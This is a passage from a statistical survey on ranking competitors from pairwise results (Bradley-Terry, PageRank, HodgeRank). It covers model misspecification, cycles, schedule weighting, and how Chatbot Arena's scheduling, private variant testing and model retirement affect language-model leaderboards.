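*Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) cites two results that seem to conflict because they use different standards. In the first, random-walk ranking and penalised Bradley-Terry are both optimal for finding the top K. In the second, where the aim is to get most of the top K right, Bradley-Terry is optimal and random-walk ranking is not. The first result leaves out constant factors in the number of matches each method needs, while the second includes them. Random-walk ranking may therefore need more matches for the same accuracy, but only by a constant factor.

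The two methods differ because they weight matches differently. Fang and colleagues describe a procedure that turns one method into the other. It starts with a random walk that, for win counts, gives loss-scaled PageRank. It then divides each c_ij by π_i + π_j, the sum of the two competitors' estimated strengths, and recalculates the ratings. Repeating these two steps leads to the Bradley-Terry estimates. The division reduces the weight of matches involving very strong competitors.

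In the earlier five-team round robin, loss-scaled PageRank ranked E above C because E's only win was over the top team. One round of reweighting raises A's rating from 3 to 6.7, B's from 2 to 5.6, C's from 0.67 to 1.6 and D's from 0.33 to 0.43, and leaves E's at 1. This puts C above E, and further rounds bring D and E level, as in the Bradley-Terry ranking. A related two-step method can match Bradley-Terry's accuracy in large samples if the schedule meets certain conditions.

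Without reweighting, extra matches can make a random-walk ranking less accurate, even if all the results are honest. Suppose U and V are equally strong and have played each other 1,000 times. Bradley-Terry and loss-scaled PageRank both estimate the difference in their log-strengths with a standard error of about 0.06. Now suppose U and V each also play 1,000 matches against T, which is 100 times as strong. The standard error hardly changes for Bradley-Terry, but it rises to about 0.23 for loss-scaled PageRank. U and V each beat T only about ten times, but each win earns T's very large stake, so chance variation in the number of these wins outweighs much of the evidence from the 1,000 matches between U and V.

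*Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) studies the general form of this problem. An adversary sees a random schedule and can add any pairings, but can't remove matches or falsify results. The added matches can weaken the guarantees, even though an extra match never increases the large-sample variance of an estimated difference under Bradley-Terry. The usual measure of a bottleneck compares a group's matches against outsiders with all the matches its members play, so adding matches inside the group makes the bottleneck look worse. The paper's remedy is to weight the matches unequally when fitting the Bradley-Terry model, with weights chosen to make the network well balanced again.

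## When one strength number per competitor does not fit the results

Most of the accuracy results so far assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, meaning that one strength per competitor reproduces every pair's win probability. When no set of strengths can do this, the model is misspecified. Misspecification is hard to avoid with many competitors because, as Fang and colleagues point out, n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 adjustable numbers. For 129 language models, 128 numbers would have to reproduce 8,256 probabilities.

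The simplest failure is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each competitor wins half its matches and Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength. The table shows the log-strengths when one pair plays 90 matches and the other two pairs play 10 each, with the same 60% head-to-head win rates.

| Pair with 90 matches | A | B | C | Ranking |
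|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all pairs equal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| A–B | +0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B–C | 0 | +0.17 | −0.17 | B, A, C |
| C–A | −0.17 | 0 | +0.17 | C, B, A |

An organiser could put any of the three first by choosing which pair meets most often. A much smaller imbalance produces the same order. With 20 matches between A and B and ten for each other pair, the log-strengths are +0.08 for A, 0 for C and −0.08 for B. The effect is not due to chance, so collecting more matches in the same proportions would not remove it.

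This happens because the Bradley-Terry equations make each competitor's total expected wins equal its total actual wins. With 90 matches between A and B, the fitted strengths give A a 58.4% chance against B and a 54.2% chance against C. A wins 1.4 more matches against B than predicted and 1.4 fewer against C. The equations require only that these errors cancel. If the model is true, every pair's error is zero and the number of matches makes no difference. Otherwise some errors remain, and the pairs that meet most often have the most influence on how the errors are spread across pairs. The fitted strengths are then the best summary of the schedule that was played, here mostly A against B.

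Loss-scaled PageRank has the same problem. These are the results of four methods on the schedule with 90 matches between A and B:

| Competitor | Win percentage | Bradley-Terry strength (B = 1) | Loss-scaled PageRank (B = 1) | Undamped PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.46 |
| C | 50% | 1.19 | 1.24 | 0.10 |
| B | 42% | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

Undamped PageRank nearly ties A and B, which played 100 matches each, and puts C far behind because it played only 20.

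### Any failure of the odds to multiply

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that the problem can also arise without a cycle like this one. They studied the ratings at which Elo's expected change is zero, which are also the best-fitting Bradley-Terry ratings. If the odds do not multiply correctly along every chain of competitors, at least two schedules produce different ratings.

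Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone, so only one chain links any two competitors. Bradley-Terry can then match every scheduled pair's odds exactly, and the ratio between two strengths is the product of the odds along the chain. If two chains between the same competitors give different products, schedules built around each chain will give different ratings. In the cycle, A's fitted strength is 2.25 times C's if only A–B and B–C are played, but C's is 1.5 times A's if only A–B and C–A are played.

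Schedules like these also hide the misspecification. If the pairings contain no closed loop (such as A plays B, B plays C, and C plays A), Bradley-Terry always fits the results perfectly, no matter how wrong its predictions would be for pairs that never played.

The theorem concerns ratings, and a moderate misfit can leave the ranking unchanged if the competitors are far enough apart. But the order can change even without a cycle, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) pointed out for Elo in *On the Limitations of Elo*. For example, suppose J, K, M and N are listed from strongest to weakest, and each beats everyone below it 60% of the time. If the only pairings are J–N, M–N and K–M, Bradley-Terry makes J and M each 1.5 times as strong as N, and K 2.25 times as strong as N. K therefore ranks first, with a predicted 60% chance of beating J, although J actually beats K 60% of the time.

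With an even schedule, Bradley-Terry would rank these four correctly, because it then orders competitors by win totals, as in any round robin. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, show that this order is right in the long run if a better competitor does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. It may be wrong if the better competitor is only more likely to win their direct meetings. Suppose X beats Y and Z 55% of the time each, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. X's average win rate is 55% and Y's is 67.5%, so Y ranks first even though it loses to X more often than not. People could reasonably disagree about whether that ranking is a mistake.

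### Weighting each result by how rarely its pair meets

If an even schedule gives the ranking you want, you can imitate one by giving more weight to results from pairs that seldom meet. LMSYS did this in its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena. It defined a model's score as the Bradley-Terry rating that would fit best if every pair were equally likely to appear, and estimated it by dividing each vote by the probability of selecting that pair. In the notation of the win matrix, the log-likelihood becomes

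Σ_i Σ_j (c_ij / P_ij) · log(π_i / (π_i + π_j))

where P_ij is the probability that a match is between i and j.

In the cycle with 90 matches between A and B, P is 90/110 for that pair and 10/110 for each of the others. A result between A and B therefore counts one ninth as much as a result from either other pair. After weighting, each pair contributes the equivalent of 66 wins and 44 losses, so the three competitors tie again. Rank Centrality also ties them because it uses win fractions.

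Weighting adds noise because it gives a few results from rare pairs a large influence. If the three competitors were equally strong, ordinary Bradley-Terry would estimate the difference in log-strength between A and B from 110 matches with a standard error of 0.21. Weighting raises this to 0.33, about as much as discarding 60% of the matches would.

If the cycle is real, weighting removes an error of 0.34 in the gap between A and B. With 110 matches, that error is about as large as the standard error that remains, so weighting is of doubtful value. With 11,000 matches in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.03, but the error from not weighting would still be 0.34.

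LMSYS also calculated its uncertainty intervals with a "sandwich" formula, which remains valid in large samples even when the model is false. These intervals measure how much the scores would vary if LMSYS collected the votes again, not how well the scores predict individual pairs. With millions of votes on the three-way cycle, the intervals would be tiny, but every pair's predicted win rate would still be off by ten percentage points.

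Weighting cannot correct for pairs that never met, so LMSYS's method requires every pair to have a probability of selection above some fixed minimum. If C and A never play, the weighted fit still makes A 2.25 times as strong as C and predicts that A would win 69% of their matches, when it would actually win 40%.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from votes on creative writing in Italian. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 beat an experimental Amazon model. Neither model in the first pair had been compared with either model in the second. The weighted Bradley-Terry fit still ranked all four, placing o3 and the Amazon model between the other two.

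Even with every pair equally weighted, the ranking depends on which systems take part. If an exact copy of C joins the cycle, B now has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to. B's average win rate rises to 53%, A's falls to 47%, and C and its copy stay at 50%, so the three-way tie becomes a ranking with B first and A last. Equal weighting removes the effect of how often pairs meet, but a company that enters several versions of a model could still change the order of its competitors.

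### Measuring the misfit in arena votes

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight large datasets, including chess, tennis and Go, as well as 1.49 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. They estimated ratings from half the matches, then checked whether adding those ratings as extra information improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If the model were true, any improvement should be due to chance. They rejected the model for every dataset. On the arena data, however, the ratings did not improve the fit by more than chance would explain, and they rejected the model only after trying a different kind of extra information (p = 0.001).

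With so many votes, a test can detect departures that are too small to matter in practice. Tang and colleagues also compared how well several methods predicted each result from the earlier ones. On the arena, Elo's average log loss was 0.661, compared with 0.662 for a method that used only each pair's own past results. Giving each side a 50% chance every time would score 0.693. The pairwise method can represent any cycle, but it has to learn a separate win rate for every pair. In simulations, such flexible methods did worse than Elo when players had few games each, and could do better when they had many. The arena comparison therefore shows that learning every pair separately did not improve predictions, but not that the misfit is small.

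A method called HodgeRank measures the misfit more directly. It finds the ratings r whose differences come closest to the observed differences between competitors, by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ (y_ij − (r_i − r_j))²

Here y_ij could be the log-odds that i beats j, or a score margin. Ratings can explain only the part of y_ij that adds up along chains. The remainder is the cyclic part, and its share of the total sum of squares measures the misfit. For A, B and C the cyclic share is 100%. For J, K, M and N, with every pair included, it is one sixth, even though they have a clear order and no cycle. A cyclic share above zero therefore shows that the odds do not multiply along chains, but it doesn't prove that any group of competitors beat each other in a circle.

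*Ranking football teams via the higher-order decomposition of performance networks* (Chacoma, Perotti and Billoni, 2026) applies HodgeRank to the 2017–18 season of five European football leagues. It compares teams on eight measures of play, such as shots and time in possession. The analysis indicates that a large cyclic part in these comparisons limits how well the ratings can reproduce the league table. Every team played every other team in its league twice, so an uneven schedule could not have caused the cycles.

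For language models, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) calculated the cyclic share from 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Luck alone produces some cyclic share, so the paper also calculated it for 2,000 sets of votes simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The real share was larger than nearly all of the simulated ones (p = 0.008). The paper attributes this to voters' limited attention, but acknowledges that combining different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern.

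### Models that are nearly the same

Similarity between models is an easier source of misfit to identify. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes to test whether closely related models follow the Bradley-Terry rule. Economists and psychologists have long known that people favor one of two similar options more consistently than the options' overall appeal would suggest. When two answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, voters choose based on the few remaining differences.

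The arena votes follow this pattern. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. To measure the effect in general, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the difference in log-strength by a factor k:

log-odds of i beating j = k · (λ_i − λ_j)

The factor k multiplies the log-odds of winning predicted from the two models' strengths. With k set to 1 for unrelated models, the estimates were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% chance of winning to 76%. Limited attention should have the opposite effect, since it would make voters less decisive about models that are hard to tell apart.

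A smaller set of votes on newer models also gave factors above 1, though with more uncertainty. The estimates depend on how ties are counted, because related models tie more often. Versions of the same model tie in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting ties as half-wins, as the arena does, lowers the factor for versions of the same model from 1.37 to 1.19.

The schedule affects the ratings here because direct matches and matches against other opponents imply different gaps. For the two Llama models, the direct votes imply a gap of about 105 Elo points, while the results against shared opponents imply about 73. Their order is the same either way, but the 32-point difference could move one of them past a third model with a similar rating.

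On the actual arena schedule, correcting for family relationships changes the ranking very little because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction moved the average model by 2.2 Elo points and none by more than eight. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The misfit matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate that win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, however many there were.

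Ameli and colleagues had already extended the model in a way that can capture such relationships without knowing which models are related. They treat each model's performance as varying from match to match, and allow the variations of two models to be correlated:

log-odds of i beating j = (μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_ii + σ_jj − 2σ_ij)

Here μ is a model's average performance, σ_ii is its variance and σ_ij is its covariance with another model. If two models tend to do well and badly together, σ_ij is large, the denominator is small and the better one wins more consistently.

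Neither this formula nor the factor k can represent a cycle, because the model with the higher average is always the favourite. To represent the cycle among A, B and C, a method must give each competitor at least two numbers, which can describe how competitors' styles interact. Such a method can correctly predict matches between the three, but it does not determine how to rank them.

Bakshi and colleagues tested both kinds of extension on held-out arena votes. Neither the correlated model nor one that allows cycles reduced the overall log loss by more than about 0.02%. The family correction reduced it by about 0.09%, almost entirely by predicting ties better. The cyclic part of arena votes thus seems real, but nobody has yet found a way to use it to improve predictions much.

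### Voters and tasks that differ

A cycle can appear in the combined votes even if no individual voter has circular preferences. Suppose the voters form three equal groups. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. If everyone votes for their preferred model 80% of the time, the combined votes produce the earlier cycle, with each model beating the next 60% of the time.

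When voters differ, the results also depend on who judges which pair. If the second group judged none of the matches between A and B, A would win 80% of them instead of 60%. Weighting by how often the pair meets would not correct this, because the win rate itself has changed.

Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings by language, language family and task to about 89,000 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 52 models, in 116 languages. They gave more weight to votes on pairs that met rarely. The top five models overall moved by between five and 14 places on average in the rankings for individual language families. Grok-4, third overall, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. Splitting the votes by task alone made much less difference.

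The evidence that these differences are real is weaker than the size of the changes suggests. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, and a ranking of 52 models has 51 adjustable numbers. With so few votes, a ranking could fit almost perfectly even if the voters had chosen at random. They also judged the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. Rankings from random groups of votes showed smaller gaps between models. If those groups were of similar size, this suggests that language has some effect.

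They report that five specialised rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking gives the winner a sufficiently high probability. But five random rankings that all made confident predictions would cover about 97% of votes, because all five would be wrong only 1 time in 32. They also report that roughly 70% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair. This doesn't show that voters have different tastes, since 80% of votes cancel out when one model beats another by 60 votes to 40.

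Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show that even perfect pairwise results can hide disagreement among voters. They describe two imaginary groups of voters ranking six models, a to f. In the first group, 60% rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the second, voters have ten different orders, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. In both groups, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so an even schedule gives the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f. Everyone in the second group would find their favourite among the top three models, but 40% of the first group would find only the three they like least.

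Haghtalab and colleagues propose a requirement called local stability to prevent this. For a list of the top k models, no more than one voter in k may prefer the same outside model to everything on the list. The list a, b, c fails for the first group, because 40% of voters, more than a third, prefer f to all three.

They then tested Bradley-Terry rankings in a simulation based on real arena votes. It treated the 20 largest prompt categories as groups of users, with each group's preferences clustered around the ranking for its category. The Bradley-Terry top five failed the requirement when preferences within each group were fairly similar, and the top four also failed when those preferences were most similar. Both passed when preferences within groups varied widely. Real users may not form such groups, so the simulation shows that the problem could occur on an arena but not how common it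 is.

Reweighting pairs cannot distinguish the two imaginary groups, because every pair has the same win rate in both. Haghtalab and colleagues instead propose asking each user for several comparisons, roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and choosing some of them based on earlier answers.

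## How language-model contests are scheduled, and how that differs from sport

On an arena, every match starts with a user's prompt. The platform picks two models, shows their answers side by side, and reveals the models' names only after the user votes. The university project behind Chatbot Arena later became a company, LMArena, which now calls itself Arena. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that its users had submitted more than ten million comparisons by June 2026.

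In Arena's battle mode, users can keep talking to the same pair of models until they vote, according to *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026. Arena then draws two new models for the next reply. Users can pick both models in another mode, but those votes don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Users therefore can't influence the ranking by arranging matches that suit a favourite.

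Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from a second kind of match. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment, begun that March, that turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly drawn models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both advantages in its Bradley-Terry fit, much as a football model estimates home advantage.

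### How Arena picks pairs and computes scores

Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires every match to include at least one publicly available model. At least 20% of matches must be between two public models, so up to 80% may involve a model that the public ranking doesn't show. Because two unreleased models are never matched against each other, Arena can compare them only through public opponents.

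Each public model normally has the same chance of selection, but Arena makes adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, cited extra matches for new and leading models as an example. Neither version gives a figure for these adjustments.

A public model joins the ranking after at least 1,000 votes, and its developer can't stop the test once it has begun. Arena may retire the model from matches if it is no longer accessible, a newer version exists, or several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models.

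Since July 2025, Arena's Bradley-Terry fit has given less weight to matches between models that often face each other, as LMSYS proposed in 2024. The change widened the uncertainty intervals and produced more ties. Arena now gives each model its own rank, along with the best and worst ranks the intervals allow.

Weighting can't make up for pairs of models that never met, such as a retired model and one that arrived later, or for win rates that change as users ask different questions. Arena's policy therefore goes too far in stating that, because of the weighting, the scores "remain unbiased" however Arena sets the sampling probabilities.

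Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. In July 2025 it tightened its limit on votes from the most often repeated prompts, a filter that removes about 10% of votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, which make up less than 4%. Arena has published the code that calculates the ranking, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but it releases only a fraction of the votes.

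### An outside audit

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, is the most detailed outside study of the schedule. It covers about two million matches and 243 models from 42 providers. The platform's public data leave out matches with unreleased models. To find such matches, the researchers collected about 5,800 matches from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the unnamed models to identify their developers. They acknowledge that this method can misidentify some models.

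The reported figures are the highest share of a day's matches that any one model from each company reached: 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the least-sampled company. With 60 models in rotation, equal sampling would put each model in 3.3% of matches, because every match has two places.

Daily maximums exaggerate the differences somewhat. If the researchers collected their 5,800 matches evenly over three months, each day's sample was about 65, and a model with a true rate of 20% would exceed 30% on about two days by chance. Companies with more models also have more chances of a high maximum. But a tenfold gap is too large to be chance, and the platform confirms that it favours the best models.

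The researchers also found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main arena in the month before the company launched Llama 4, and another 16 on the arena for images. Google had ten on the main arena. A developer could see the scores of all its variants, release the best one, and leave the other scores unpublished. This selective reporting breaks the Bradley-Terry model's requirement that nobody discard results after seeing them.

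Choosing the variant with the highest score raises the rating even if all the variants are identical, because one will have had the luckiest votes. The table shows the expected gain from luck alone, in Elo points, if the opponents are evenly matched with the variants and have well-established ratings.

| Identical copies tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
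| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company that can choose to publish only the higher score always benefits from such gaps. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

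In a simulation, the researchers also let the variants differ in true quality, around an average of 1200. They report that the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above a single submission, but in their summary they give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. Either is possible, because the gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose. If quality follows a normal distribution, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten implies about 65.

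The part of the gain that comes from real quality does not make the published rating wrong, because the company releases the better model. It still gives the company an advantage over a rival with only one attempt. In another simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average outranked a stronger company this way.

### What happens when models leave

Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025 the platform had almost stopped sampling 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of the models whose weights anyone can download and 80% of the proprietary ones.

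To test the effect on rankings, the researchers simulated four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 matches were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When D left after the first 1,000 matches, the Bradley-Terry ranking placed B and C higher, and A and D lower, than when all four stayed. B's early wins over D still counted, but D had left before the matches shifted towards the second task, where D was stronger.

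Weighting every pair equally would not fix this. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's invented win rates, so the simulation can't show how far removals moved the real ranking. But the arena's prompts have changed a lot, with the share in languages other than English rising from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

In a separate simulation, seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450 played 2,000 matches. The Bradley-Terry ranking matched the true order when every pair could meet. When the researchers restricted the pairings, the four weakest models came out in the wrong order. Because the simulated results followed the Bradley-Terry curve, any connected schedule would have given the right order with enough matches, so the errors came from missing or weak links. Singh and colleagues warn that removals could split the real network into separate groups, but do not show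 that this had happened.

### The platform's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected most of the criticism but promised some changes. It calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. That figure is close to the 14 points in the table of identical copies, but it measures only luck, while most of the gain in the researchers' simulation came from real differences between variants. LMArena considers those gains legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

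LMArena also objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put the share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues estimate 29.7% for models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for fully open-source models, or 38.6% combined. The two sides therefore nearly agree on the numbers and differ mainly over which models to call open.

LMArena replied that every company could privately test as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, since LMSYS (2024) had already published rules for testing unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. A later version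 of the *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes that statement.

LMArena also began a public list of retired models in June 2025. In September, it started marking scores as preliminary for models that had collected votes before their release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. New votes dilute the lucky gain from the earlier ones only gradually. If 3,000 new votes join 3,000 old ones, half of the gain remains.

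Arena has not adopted the proposal Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, which was to publish the score of every variant tested. Under the 2026 policy, Arena still reports an unreleased model's results privately to its developer, who can withdraw the model at any time. The policy also sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, though the researchers had suggested one, such as three at a time. Both sides have a commercial interest. Cohere competes on the arena, and Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Constantin reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

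### A league season and an arena

A sports league publishes its fixtures before the season and rarely changes them, whereas a language-model arena can change its schedule every day. Arena's changelog lists new models on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026, counting all its leaderboards.

This freedom could make a ranking more accurate, because the platform can arrange matches where the results are least certain. LMSYS proposed such a rule in 2024. If a pair has n votes so far and v is the estimated variance of its results, the probability of choosing that pair is proportional to

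√(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

The rule chooses each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the uncertainty in the pair's win rate. With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be chosen as one with 1,000. Singh and colleagues recommend the rule but found no evidence that the platform was using it in 2025.

Language models also play far more matches than sports teams. A college football team plays about 13 games in a season. Against evenly matched opponents of known strength, 13 games would determine its rating to within about 190 Elo points either way, at 95% confidence. A model needs 1,000 votes to enter Arena's ranking, which reduces this margin to about 22 points. In football, luck can therefore easily outweigh any error that the schedule causes. On an arena, more votes reduce the effect of luck, but not the error from changing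 prompts or a poorly fitting statistical model.

A football team changes during the season as players are injured or improve, so nobody can replay September's match with September's team. But anyone who has kept a language model's weights can run exactly the same version years later. This is harder when only the developer has the weights, and Arena only requires the developer of a newly listed model to keep it available for 30 days. The company that runs the model can matter too. In September 2025, Arena listed versions of the image generator Seedream 4 on another company's servers as separate models because of "differences in hosting".

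Football matches all follow the same rules and are decided by the score, whereas each user of a language-model arena sets a different task and judges the answers by personal taste. *SciArena*, the arena for questions about scientific literature, removes some of this variation. It draws two models at random for each question, gives both the same 30 passages from research papers, and converts their answers to plain text so that formatting can't sway the vote. The researchers who use it still choose the questions and judge the answers. They rated both answers bad in 587 of their 20,832 votes, a result with no equivalent in football.

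Sports teams learn from their matches too, but developers who connect their own models to the arena receive every prompt those models answer. When Cohere entered three variants instead of one, its share of the arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Extra matches can therefore help a developer improve its next model's results, and no correction to the ranking formula can undo that.

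Finally, a company can enter 27 slightly different versions of a model in an arena and have only the best one listed, which a football club can't do with its team in a league. Even if the arena published every version's score, the extra versions could still affect the order of other companies' models, as the copy of C did in the three-way cycle.

### Playing every match

An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can avoid an uneven schedule by comparing every pair of models on every prompt. With 50 models there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so 500 prompts require 1,225 × 500 = 612,500 comparisons. Most of the work is in judging these comparisons, since the models write only 25,000 answers and each answer is used 49 times.

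SciArena collected about 20,000 human votes in its first eight months, and at that pace 612,500 comparisons would take about 20 years. Evaluators who want this many comparisons usually use a language model as the judge. If the judge tends to favour the answer shown first, they can show each pair in both orders, which doubles the total to 1,225,000. Adding a 51st model would require 500 new answers and 25,000 new comparisons, or 50,000 in both orders.

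Comparing every model with one fixed opponent from the same group requires fewer comparisons. For 50 models and 500 comparisons per pair, this takes 49 × 500 = 24,500 comparisons, 1/25 of the number in a full round robin. The design is fair in the sense that the other 49 models all face the same opponent, but it doesn't compare them directly with one another. The ranking can depend on which model is the opponent if the odds of A beating C don't equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

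The same 24,500 comparisons are also enough for a round robin in which each pair meets on 20 prompts instead of 500. If the models are evenly matched and the results are independent, this halves the variance of the estimated difference between two models, compared with using a single opponent. A small round robin is therefore often the better use of a limited budget, though prompts need to be assigned carefully so that no pair gets an unusual mix.

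A complete round robin removes the uneven schedule, so the ranking method doesn't have to correct for it. But 612,500 comparisons cover only 500 prompts, and different prompts or a different judge might produce a different ranking.

Developers can also prepare for a fixed set of prompts. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from the arena. They tested these against a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts chosen from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. With more arena data, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that this is not evidence about its live ranking, which uses new prompts and human votes. The objection is reasonable, but the result is directly relevant to a round robin on fixed prompts.

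### When only some models can play

Even with fixed tasks, some matches may be impossible. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 language models by the speed, memory use and energy use of the programs they wrote for 109 problems in seven programming languages. Two models are compared on a problem in a given language only if both wrote a correct program for it. The model whose program has the better measurement wins, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these results into a ranking.

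Contests between programs written by models are in some ways closer to sport than a chat arena is. Both programs do the same job on the same computer, and a measurement decides the winner. But the schedule depends on ability, because a model plays matches only on the problems it solves, and so models that solve fewer problems play fewer matches.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for the smaller number of matches, but the selection of problems can still skew the ranking. Suppose there are 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. Model S solves all 100, while model T solves only the easy ones, and T's program is faster on 36 of those. Only the 60 problems that both models solve produce matches, so T wins 60% of the matches and ranks above S. If each failure counted as a loss, T would win only 36 of 100 and rank below S. Better players also play more matches in a knockout cup, but the defeat that eliminates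 a player stays in the record, whereas PerfArena's win matrix omits failed programs.

Rua and colleagues chose this rule because any speed assigned to a program that doesn't work would be arbitrary. They separately report the share of problems solved. Their ranking therefore compares models' code only on problems that both models solve. Even then, different pairs may meet on different mixes of problems. If a third model also solves the hard problems, its matches against S include them and its matches against T do not, so a single strength may not describe S well on both mixes.

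Gaps in the schedule probably have little effect on PerfArena's rankings so far. Counting one program per model in each cell, the 13 models produced 9,455 correct programs out of a possible 9,919, or 95%. On the larger of its two problem sets, 12 models solved more than 90% of the cells, so any two of them competed in at least 80%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of that set, and no other model significantly beat it on speed, memory or energy. Harder problems would leave more gaps, and the fastest programs might then come from models that had skipped the problems on which they would have been slow.

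## Language models ranked by win networks and by Bradley-Terry

A win network can rank language models just as it ranks tennis players, but on an arena the result would depend heavily on how often the platform picks each model. Suppose two models with strengths 1.2 and 1.0, a gap of about 32 Elo points, play only opponents of strength 1. Undamped PageRank is strength times losses, so each battle adds 1.2 / (1.2 + 1), or 0.545, to the stronger model's score and 0.5 to the weaker model's. The weaker model therefore ranks higher once it has played about 9% more battles than the stronger one.

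The models' win rates are also 0.545 and 0.5. When all the opponents are equally strong, undamped PageRank ranks models by their number of wins. Random jumps don't change the 9% figure if the opponents also have equal scores and equal numbers of losses, because the jumps then add the same amount to both models' scores and reduce the rest of each score by the same proportion.

A larger gap in strength takes more battles to overcome, but doubling the number of battles is always enough.

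| Lead of the stronger model | Extra battles the weaker model needs |
|---|---|
| 10 Elo points | 3% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 52% |
| 400 | 82% |

Real arenas have had much larger imbalances than these. On Chatbot Arena in 2023, one model had fifteen times as many votes as another. If both had faced equally strong opponents, the model with fewer votes could have won 99% of its battles and still ranked below the other, as long as the other won at least 7% of its own.

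Win fractions would not be enough, because a model that has been on the arena longer has usually faced more opponents. If the model of strength 1.2 has faced 44 opponents and the model of strength 1.0 has faced 49, PageRank on win fractions still ranks the weaker model first. Loss-scaled PageRank would rank them correctly in both cases.

### A round robin of reasoning models

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applies 72 ranking methods, including PageRank, Rank Centrality and several versions of Bradley-Terry, to the same results from 20 reasoning models. These models, which work through a problem before answering, include versions of Qwen3, Phi-4 and gpt-oss. The questions came from four mathematics competitions with 30 questions each: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. Each model answered every question 80 times.

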